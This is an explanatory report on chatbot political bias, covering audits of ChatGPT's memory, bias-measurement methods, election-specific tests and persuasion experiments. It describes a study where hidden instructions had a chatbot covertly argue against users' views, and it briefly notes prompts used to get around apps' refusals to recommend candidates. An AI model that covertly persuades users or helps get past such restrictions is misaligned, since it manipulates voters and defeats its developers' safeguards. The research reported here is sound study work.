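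The Algorithms+Elections Project, run by Princeton researchers, tested ChatGPT through real users' accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans, but the researchers did not share this information with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions through each participant's account. Some were requests for voting advice, such as whom to support in Texas if the cost of living matters most. Others were about Senate candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news.

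Each account received every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so a single pair of answers would not be enough to separate the effect of memory from chance. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They read the four answers together in random order and were not told which ones had used memory.

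The researchers' first measure is the average gap between answers given with memory and answers given without it, minus the average gap between answers given in the same setting. Suppose the two answers with memory score −2 and −1, and the two without both score 0. The four gaps between settings are 2, 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.5. The gaps within settings are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Memory has therefore added 1 point of difference beyond the usual variation.

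In the real data, memory added 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On the second measure, direction, answers with memory on moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The evidence that memory changes the slant (*p* < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence for this direction (*p* < 0.05), where *p* is the probability of a result at least this large if memory made no difference.

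The judges found explicit endorsements in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time if memory had no effect. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots have recommended candidates. The two accounts are compatible, because at Princeton's rate, a million requests for voting advice would produce about 3,500 endorsements.

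Most of the slant seems to come from what an answer emphasises. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, although answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

### How much a tenth of a standard deviation matters

A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is small enough that few readers would notice it. It would move a typical answer from the middle of the range to about the 54th percentile. But some answers may have changed much more than the average. If one answer in 20 moved by 1.7 points and the rest didn't move, the average would be about the same. The Algorithms+Elections Project gives an example of a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. The answer scored 0 without memory, but with memory it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who asked about drug costs got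 an answer that scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it.

Pew's 8% of adults who used chatbots for information on the midterms amounts to about 20 million people, so even a slight change in answers reaches a lot of voters. A shift towards the user's own party would push that user's answers the same way each time, whereas random variation pushes them in different directions. An auditor who averaged over all users could miss the shift completely, because the Democratic and Republican shifts would largely cancel out. The audit didn't test whether any of this changes votes.

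The researchers call their analysis preliminary and say the numbers may change. Their participants were volunteers in five states who used one chatbot over four days, and both judges were language models. The audit could also understate the total effect of personalisation, since the chatbot still has some information about the user when memory is off.

MIT's LLM Election Observatory is a dashboard that tracks chatbots' answers about the midterms (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). Its team is similarly cautious, and told Hsu that it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

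### Unfair treatment or a useful service

Some people want a chatbot to take their politics into account. NPR has reported on voters who asked AI to help them decide whom to vote for. Someone who has spent months asking a chatbot about insulin prices may reasonably expect its comparison of two candidates to start with drug costs. Leaving out drug costs for the sake of neutrality would make the answer worse without making it fairer to anyone.

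The case for personalisation is much weaker when the user asks what happened. A question about how tariffs have affected the country has the same answer for a Democrat and a Republican, even if they disagree about whether the effects were worth it. Yet memory changed the slant of answers most for questions about news, which is a problem for defenders of personalisation. People who want mirror-image requests treated alike can object that two users sent identical words and received answers with different political slants.

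One sensible rule is that memory can change which subjects an answer covers but not how it describes them. Starting with drug prices because the user cares about them is helpful, but giving only the evidence that favors the user's party is not, unless the user asked for one side. The distinction is blurry because the choice of subjects can also slant an answer. A Democrat who hears mainly about abortion and a Republican who hears mainly about the border may each get accurate information that makes their own candidate look better.

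It also matters whether users have consented to personalisation. Someone who writes "I'm a conservative, so tell me which candidate I'd prefer" has chosen it, but someone whose chatbot has inferred their politics from old conversations may not know that its answers are being tailored. Researchers could test whether people want this by showing them a personalised and an unpersonalised answer, unlabelled, and asking which they prefer, then revealing which one used their history and asking again. If many people changed their minds, personalising answers without telling users would be hard to defend as a service to them.

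### What outsiders would need to see

The useful record of system prompts is a dated archive of every version, including any text that other software adds before the model answers. xAI's explanation of the July 2025 episode shows why the added text matters. An outside auditor could compare the archive with a sample of the text the live system received. American agencies may already ask vendors for their system prompts, but this helps the public only if someone publishes them.

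A chatbot could show who owns each site it cites and mark partisan ones. Researchers would also need to see the pages that the search retrieved but the model didn't cite, because the cited links alone can't show which side's pages were left out. Companies should also announce changes to how their chatbots select sources. Crowe (2026) reports in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers fell by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable.

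Memory is the hardest of the three for outsiders to examine because the notes are private. A company could still show users which notes influenced an answer and offer a button that repeats the question without them. It could also let volunteers donate paired answers to outside researchers through an official tool, with their party stated separately, as Princeton's participants did through the browser extension. With tens of thousands of volunteers instead of 160, researchers could tell whether the average hides a few large shifts and whether those shifts affect one party's supporters more than the other's.

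## Whether a chatbot's political bias can be measured

The Princeton researchers measured the effect of memory by comparing ChatGPT's answers with other answers from the same account. Measuring whether a chatbot leans left or right overall is harder, because researchers have to choose what to ask it and what to compare the answers with. Different choices have produced very different results, sometimes for the same model.

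### From questionnaires to free answers

In early studies, researchers mostly gave chatbots questionnaires written for people, such as the political compass test that Feng and colleagues used. The researcher presents a series of statements, tells the model to answer each on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and adds up the answers. This method is quick and easy to repeat, but few users ask a chatbot to answer a questionnaire.

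Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested whether models showed the same political leanings outside the questionnaire. Models answered differently when they weren't forced to choose an option, and differently again when they could write freely. Their answers also changed with the instruction used to force a choice and with small rewordings of the statements. Those models are now obsolete, but the problem remains. An answer given when a model can't decline or qualify may be a poor guide to what it writes for ordinary users.

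### What newer tests measure

Questionnaires are also short, usually 20 to 65 statements picked by experts. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) instead used real parliamentary motions, with 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They told each model to vote for or against each motion, then compared its votes with those of the parties. The models, mostly small or old ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, agreed more with left-wing and green parties than with conservative ones in all three countries.

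Agreement rates can mislead if a model tends to approve motions regardless of their content. Suppose Party A voted for 80% of the motions and Party B for 40%. A model that approves every motion will match Party A's votes twice as often as Party B's.

Chen and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem. They told the model which party had proposed a motion, and repeated the test with every party's name on the same text. Their index for party *x* is

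index(*x*) = average of [*R*(*x*, *i*) − *R*(no party, *i*)] × 100%

where *R* is 1 if the model votes for motion *i* and 0 if it votes against. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 unattributed motions but only 450 when they supposedly come from party *x*, the index is −15%. Right-wing parties had the clearest negative scores, and GPT-4o mini marked them down strongly in all three countries. The model's view of the policy can't explain this, because only the name changed.

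OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of free answers. The company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with slants ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Its GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers for five faults:

- User invalidation is dismissing the user's view on political grounds, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
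- User escalation is repeating and strengthening the slant of the question.
- Personal political expression is presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage is neglecting a legitimate view when the user hasn't asked for only one side.
- Political refusal is declining a political question without a good reason.

On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models. Strongly charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones. However, the overall score doesn't distinguish left-leaning from right-leaning bias, so a model could score better even if all its remaining faults favoured one party.

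OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including those about recipes and computer code. If 5% of responses concern politics, which is the low end of Jonathan Nagler's estimates, the figure becomes fewer than one in 500 political answers. The test also left out web search, which can slant an answer by itself.

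In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) let users decide what counts as slanted. More than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in most models' answers to 18 of the questions. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence, since Democrats had no partisan reason to report such a slant. But people may call an accurate answer slanted when the facts favour one side.

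In June 2026, *The Washington Post* sorted chatbots' free-form answers by the arguments they contained. If an answer about rent control gives three arguments in favour and one against, any reader can check that count, unlike a judge's overall impression. But counting ignores how good the arguments are, and someone has to decide whether "landlords will sell" and "landlords will stop building" are one argument or two.

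### Three elections

Tests before three elections in 2026 seem to contradict one another. In Sweden, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues sent six models a total of 148,302 requests, which combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as essays and speeches, and three ways of framing each request (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). Chalmers University of Technology announced the results in *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), which named Grok as the exception.

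The research studio Convovo told two models, Grok and GPT, to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's report on the test, 92% of Grok's picks were Republicans and 97% of GPT's were Democrats.

In Spain, researchers from the Open University of Catalonia and the firm Science4Insights put 61 questions, such as which party handles immigration best, to six AI assistants in four languages. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that 10.2% of the 1,464 answers recommended a party.

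| | Sweden | United States | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT Chat Latest (May 2026), Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 2512 | GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Google AI Mode, Google AI Overview (versions not reported) |
| Request | Write a text about a proposal | Name one candidate | Which party is best on an issue? |
| Instruction not to hedge | No | Yes | No |
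| GPT or ChatGPT | Mostly neutral on 77 of 107 proposals | 97% Democrats | Named a party in 14.3% of answers |
| Grok | More conservative than the others on migration, crime and gender | 92% Republicans | Named a party in 40.6% of answers |

GPT's results are compatible if it usually stays neutral when that is an option and otherwise prefers Democrats. Grok's are compatible too, since it leaned further right than the other models in Sweden and chose Republicans in the United States. But the results come from different versions of the models, so comparing them can't prove either explanation.

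The Spanish party totals mainly reflect Grok's answers. Each assistant answered 244 questions, so Grok gave about 99 of the 149 answers that recommended a party and ChatGPT about 35. The Socialists received 23.6% of all recommendations and the conservative People's Party (PP) 15.7%. Eleven days later, Carbonell (2026) reported in *La IA vira cap a la dreta* that assistants leaned towards the PP when they recommended a party. It is unclear why the results differ, but with so few recommendations, a modest change in one chatbot could reverse the order of the two parties.

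### How an even-handed model can take sides

Anthropic's paired-prompt test asks a chatbot for one answer for each side and compares their quality. Convovo asked for a single answer, which could favour only one side. The same hypothetical model could therefore do well on the first test and look extremely partisan on the second.

| Request | Response | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs of persuasive essays, one for each party | Equally good essays in 99 pairs | 99% even-handed |
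| "Who should I vote for?" in 100 races | Declines every time | No visible lean |
| The same question, with refusal forbidden | Chooses Party A 97 times | 97% for Party A |

A speechwriter could write equally well for both parties and still vote for the same one at every election. Similarly, Phan and colleagues' retrained Qwen model was consistent but still leaned left.

Forced choices also don't show how strong a preference is. Suppose a model rates every Democratic candidate 51 out of 100 and every Republican 50. If it always picks the higher-rated candidate, it will choose the Democrat every time, just as it would if the ratings were 90 and 10. Researchers could measure the strength of the preference by changing the facts about the candidates until the model's choice changes. In Convovo's results, Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a controversy such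 as sexual harassment claims, which suggests that such facts can affect its choice. By contrast, GPT still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 races in heavily Republican districts, so local opinion seems to have had little influence on it.

Resisting pressure from a user is a separate skill. The AI company Vetto tested neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, with another model playing the user. Grok 4.3 had the highest pass rate, at 72%, compared with 34% for GPT-5.5. Bruinsma and colleagues tested the same version of Grok and found it the most politically distinctive of their six models. A model that sticks to its position may do well in Vetto's test even if that position leans to one side.

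Tapan Parikh, who led the Convovo study, argues that a preference a model shows when ordered to choose could also affect its ordinary answers, for example when a user asks which issues matter most in an election. The models' web searches offer some support. GPT searched more for healthcare and abortion and sometimes left out the Republican candidate, while Grok focused on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. But the models ran these searches after being ordered to choose, and Parikh suspects the searches served to justify an existing lean. A neutral question might lead to different searches.

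### Wording and language

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5, about 24 mostly international disputes. They reworded the questions, added arguments, reversed the framing and translated the prompts. The model's position stayed the same in 118 (55%) of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Changing the language had the largest effect, and models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used.

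Some of the other changes may not be inconsistent. One pair of questions was about whether Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether Israelis are entitled to theirs. Anyone who supports a two-state solution could answer yes to both. The 55% may therefore understate how consistent the models are.

The Swedish test has a different problem with wording. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral request is an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites the model to argue in favour. For every proposal, fewer than half of each model's texts argued against it, even though the list included leaving the EU and leaving NATO. The "neutral" results therefore seem to measure a tendency to go along with a proposal as well as political lean. This matters less for comparisons between models, because they all received the same requests. Grok still stood out on requiring health and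 education staff to report undocumented migrants, averaging +1.22 on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), compared with −0.03 for the other five models.

### The model and the product

Convovo used the developer interface, through which other companies build products on a model. OpenAI objected that this doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. In the same study, the ChatGPT and Grok apps both declined to recommend a candidate. The objection is fair for ordinary ChatGPT users, but it doesn't apply to products that other companies build on the model. Parikh also later got both apps to give similar recommendations by using simple prompts designed to get around their restrictions.

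Researchers who use the developer interface may not be testing the bare model either. Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see. Web search also made a big difference. When Parikh repeated the test for 30 races without it, GPT chose the Democrat in 24, the Republican in one and nobody in five. Grok declined to choose in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is in the model itself, while Grok's comes from its searches.

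The evidence is better for GPT than for Grok. Grok may have declined to choose because it had too little information about the candidates without searching, and three choices are too few to establish what it would otherwise choose. Its answers with search did show a lean, which a test that reported only the refusals would have missed. If the test had reported only the answers with search, it couldn't have shown how much search contributed.

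Results also go out of date. In Spain, ChatGPT named a party in more than 43% of answers in January but only 14.3% in November. In *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025), the conservative site PJ Media complained of the opposite of what Convovo found. The article described one writer's experience with an earlier version of Grok, so both accounts may be accurate.

### Judges with politics of their own

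Few teams can afford to have people read 148,000 texts, so most use a language model as the judge. A judge with a political lean can make a balanced model look biased. Suppose a model writes 50 mildly left-wing texts and 50 mildly right-wing ones. The judge labels 40 of the right-wing texts as right-wing but only 25 of the left-wing texts as left-wing, and labels the rest neutral. The model will appear to lean right by 40 texts to 25, solely because of the judge's errors.

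Bruinsma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort texts, some of which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. They set aside 540 texts for two people to check but published before the check was finished. Alali and colleagues checked a sample of 60 labels from their judge, and 58 were correct. This suggests the judge was accurate overall, but 60 labels are too few to show whether it made more mistakes with one side's views.

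Vetto used a panel of four models as judges and warned that both human and AI judges may have political biases. A panel can't remove a bias that all its members share, and Fulay and colleagues' results with reward models trained for truthfulness give some reason to expect a shared bias.

### Where to put the centre

The Swedish researchers compared models with parties by calculating an average distance. For each of 97 proposals, a party's position is −2, −1, +1 or +2, and a model's position, *b*, is the average of its texts on the same scale. The distance between model *m* and party *p* is

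*D*(*m*, *p*) = average of |*b*(*m*, *i*) − position(*p*, *i*)| over all proposals *i*

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, with distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but no difference between parties was statistically significant. Grok was almost exactly as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party, as to the Social Democrats.

A flaw in this measure makes "near the centre" hard to interpret. A perfectly neutral model always has a position of 0, so its distance from a party is 1 wherever the party has a mild opinion and 2 wherever it has a strong one, regardless of direction. A party with strong opinions on half the proposals is 1.5 away, and one with strong opinions on 80% is 1.8 away. The neutral model is therefore closest to the party with the fewest strong opinions, which needn't be in the centre. All the reported distances, from 1.45 to 1.92, are within the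 range that a neutral model could produce. Looking only at proposals that divide the parties, and at which side the model takes, would avoid this problem.

Even a perfect distance measure would need a reference point. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a similar American study in which every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the political context explains the difference, because Sweden is generally further left than the United States. The same paragraph on public healthcare could be considered moderate in Sweden and left-wing in the United States.

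In the Spanish figures, whether chatbots favoured the Socialists or short-changed them depends on the standard used. If the five parties named most often should split their combined recommendations equally, each should get about 14.7% of the total, so the Socialists' 23.6% is much too high and the PP's 15.7% is slightly too high. If recommendations should match votes, both parties got too few, since each won roughly a third of the vote at the 2023 general election, and the PP's shortfall is larger. If a chatbot should never recommend a party, all 280 recommendations were wrong.

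### What a sound test would combine

A good test would start with questions people actually ask chatbots. Evertune's *What AI Models Are Saying to Voters Ahead of the Midterms* counted about 650,000 prompts a week about Republicans or Democrats in August, but only about 40,000 focused on the midterms. Most of the test questions should therefore be about policies, politicians and news, with forced-choice questions as a separate stress test. Researchers should ask each question in several wordings, repeat it to measure chance variation, and report refusals separately from neutral answers.

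Auditors should run the same questions through the consumer product and the developer interface, with web search on and off, and record the date and version. Some test accounts should have a real history of use, because Princeton's audit found that memory can shift answers. Auditors should also swap party names in otherwise identical texts, as Chen and colleagues did, since this reveals unequal treatment without requiring anyone to define a political centre.

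Supporters of several parties should judge a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. If AI judges disagree with these people more often about one side's arguments, researchers can estimate the error and correct for it. Researchers should report results for each issue, because a model that leans left on climate and right on crime could look centrist in an overall score. If they need to define a political centre, they should publish results for several definitions, such as the midpoint between parties and the position of the average voter.

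Measuring bias in party recommendations requires a standard for judging which recommendations are better. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models profiles of invented Japanese voters with varying policy views and asked for recommendations among 11 parties. A researcher could check such recommendations against the parties' published positions. If a model sent left-wing voters to right-wing parties as often as it sent right-wing voters to left-wing parties, its mistakes wouldn't favour either side. If nearly all the mistakes went one way, the model would have a measurable bias, even if it had never expressed a political opinion.

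## Whether biased systems change political opinions

A chatbot's political bias can be unfair to a party even if it changes nobody's mind, but most people who complain about such bias worry that it will influence voters. A system could influence people by openly arguing for a position, by giving one-sided answers to ordinary questions, or by suggesting slanted words while they write. In most experiments, researchers told a model to be biased, so the results are weaker evidence about the effects of unintended bias.

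### Openly persuasive conversations

Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments on a Massachusetts ballot measure and on elections in Canada and Poland. The shifts were larger than those usually found for political advertising, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. However, Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

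Chatbots seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Storytelling and moral appeals were less persuasive than facts, and tailoring arguments to the user added less than half a point on average.

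The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under the other instructions, but only 62% were when it was told to persuade with information. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, because another model told to invent facts made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Most of the human groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, and AI's lead over them, in points on a 100-point scale.

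| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

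In a follow-up with the same participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

### One-sided answers to ordinary questions

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics want information rather than a debate. Fisher, Feng and colleagues studied this situation in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each person used GPT-3.5 with liberal, conservative or neutral instructions, and nobody knew that the chatbot might be biased. In one task, participants asked about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. About 81% began by asking what the subject was.

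Participants' opinions often moved towards the chatbot's side. On causes that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift as Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the conservative chatbot didn't shift significantly more than those who used the neutral one, possibly because they already agreed with it.

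In a second task, participants divided a city's spare money among four services and asked the chatbot for feedback. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Recognising the bias didn't reduce its effect. These are substantial changes, but the topics were unfamiliar or the decisions hypothetical, and the researchers measured the results immediately.

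A test of GPT-4o's own lean found a smaller effect. For *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which the researchers told to write as a historian and teacher, without asking for a slant. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), opinions on related issues averaged 3.47 after the Wikipedia summaries and 3.57 after GPT-4o's, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Summaries with a deliberately liberal slant had twice that effect.

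This is the most direct evidence here that an unintended lean can influence readers, but it is fairly weak. The effect of the default summaries wasn't statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Wikipedia may also have a lean, so comparing the summaries with it can't show how either source differs from a neutral account.

### Slanted writing suggestions

A writing assistant can introduce an argument before the user has decided what to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favoured one answer. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these participants were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's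 answer. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested biased autocomplete suggestions on 2,582 people in two experiments. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Opinions moved about half a point on a five-point scale towards the position the suggestions favoured, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text (Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*). Warnings about possible bias didn't meaningfully reduce the effect.

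*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. People who write with AI suggestions spend less effort retrieving their own ideas from memory and more on evaluating and developing the suggested ones. Someone who rejects a suggestion still has to think about it. But both autocomplete studies measured opinions in a survey after the writing task, which can't show whether the change lasts. They also used assistants that researchers had deliberately biased, so ordinary autocomplete may have a much weaker effect.

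### Eight weeks of covert argument

The strongest test of persuasion in everyday use took place between August and October 2026. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with web search and other features of commercial products. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who first used it for four weeks to become familiar with it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups:

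- For 1,422 people, hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It could add one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where they fitted naturally.
- Another 1,106 used the chatbot without those instructions.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but after eight weeks they had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

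Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot measure. Covert argument changed the result by 1 percentage point, with a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7, so the effect may have been zero. The open conversation changed the result by 21 points.

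One reason for the weak effect is that few people saw the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested economic topics to discuss, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary users might have encountered the subject even less.

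The argument also had little effect on the people who received it. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. A brief remark in a conversation about something else is easy to ignore. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the subject received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with few openings, but they were no more persuaded.

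The covert group was slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Their actual use didn't fall detectably during the experiment, so it is still uncertain how much business a company would lose by persuading users covertly.

### What this implies for unintended bias

These results are good evidence that a company could not easily shift opinion by inserting political remarks into unrelated conversations. They are less informative about an unintended lean, which appears in a chatbot's answers when users ask political questions, so the chatbot doesn't have to steer a conversation about household budgets towards politics.

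A pilot test on the same platform came closer to that situation. Velez and colleagues had participants discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented only its mental health benefits or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was too small to detect. This is similar to the effect of GPT-4o's history summaries, but the researchers had again paid people to engage with the subject.

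People rarely bring up elections in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that information seeking, writing and document processing make up 89.5% of what users ask for in political exchanges. A slanted answer could influence someone looking for information, but it probably matters less to someone who needs help with a government form.

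The experiment also covered only one issue, basic income, on which opinions should be fairly easy to change. People may resist more on abortion or immigration. But a system's general political lean could affect its answers on dozens of subjects for years, and eight weeks of argument about one subject can't show whether those effects add up. The researchers also dropped a planned follow-up survey because the initial effect was so small.

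A lean towards the user's own side, like the small one Princeton researchers found with ChatGPT's memory, might change opinions less. In an experiment described in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days but did not increase it. Shu and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well, since summaries with a conservative slant mainly moved readers who were already conservative.

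### What voters can gain

The information that makes chatbots persuasive can also be useful. A 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Ceron and colleagues, estimated that about 13% of eligible British voters may have used conversational AI to inform their voting decisions. The study also found that using AI increased political knowledge about as much as searching the web, so people who would not have searched could still benefit from chatbots.

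In a separate study of a voting-advice chatbot, *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), participants generally agreed that they understood the political landscape better after using it, with a median answer of 5 on a seven-point scale. However, people are not always good judges of what they have learned, and participants who already liked AI reported larger gains.

Any harm from a slanted answer depends on what the answer replaces. A voter who reads a slightly slanted summary instead of a misleading campaign leaflet may end up better informed, while one who would otherwise have read several good newspapers may not. A change of opinion isn't proof of harm, because learning an accurate fact is a good reason to change one's mind. To isolate the effect of slant, researchers would have to compare answers that contain equally accurate information but select or describe it differently.

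### How a small shift could affect an election

Suppose a million people vote in a race between candidates A and B. Let *r* be the share of voters who ask a chatbot about the race, and let *s* be the net share of those users whom a slant moves from B to A. Each switch takes a vote from B and gives one to A, so

change in A's lead = 2 × *r* × *s*

The first two rows of the table use an *s* of 1%, taken from the basic income experiment. The third row assumes 15% of this effect is left by election day, roughly the share of AI's effect that remained after five to ten months in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study.

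| Voters who ask (*r*) | Net switch (*s*) | Votes switched | Change in A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1% | 800 | 0.16 points |
| 40% | 1% | 4,000 | 0.80 points |
| 40% | 0.15% | 600 | 0.12 points |

The 8% and 40% are the lowest and highest survey estimates of the share of adults who get election information from chatbots. The calculation assumes that voters use chatbots as much as other adults, that every answer favours A, and that a changed opinion means a changed vote. It also assumes that nobody hears a reply from B's campaign. These assumptions probably make the calculated shift too large, since people are more attached to their party than to a view on basic income. A shift of this size could still decide a very close race, but it would rarely matter in others.

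Laboratory effects are much larger partly because participants agree to take part. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that people must receive a persuasive message as well as accept it, and an experiment guarantees that they receive it. The same problem affects comparisons with advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which chatbots persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. But campaigns can show an advertisement to millions of people who never asked for it, while people usually have to start a conversation with a chatbot themselves.

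Experiments could also underestimate the total effect. They usually don't capture years of use, trust that gradually builds, or the spread of slanted wording between people. If journalists and campaign staff write with the same biased assistant, their readers could absorb its slant without using AI themselves.

### A field experiment on real users

A chatbot company could settle much of this with an experiment that reduces an existing lean instead of adding one. For six months before an election, it would randomly assign consenting users to three groups. The first would keep the current chatbot, the second would get a version retrained to answer political questions more evenly, and the third would get a version that answers political questions with ordinary search results. If the first group's opinions ended up further in the direction of the chatbot's lean than the second group's, the lean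 would be the likely cause. Comparing both groups with the third would show whether chatbots leave voters better or worse informed than search does.

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in how an evenly divided electorate votes, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² = 39,200 people

The study would need fewer participants if researchers adjusted for people's earlier opinions. Including people who never discuss politics with a chatbot would make the required sample far larger, so the company should recruit users who have already asked political questions. Researchers would survey them before the election, just after it and several months later, and could check turnout against public voting records.

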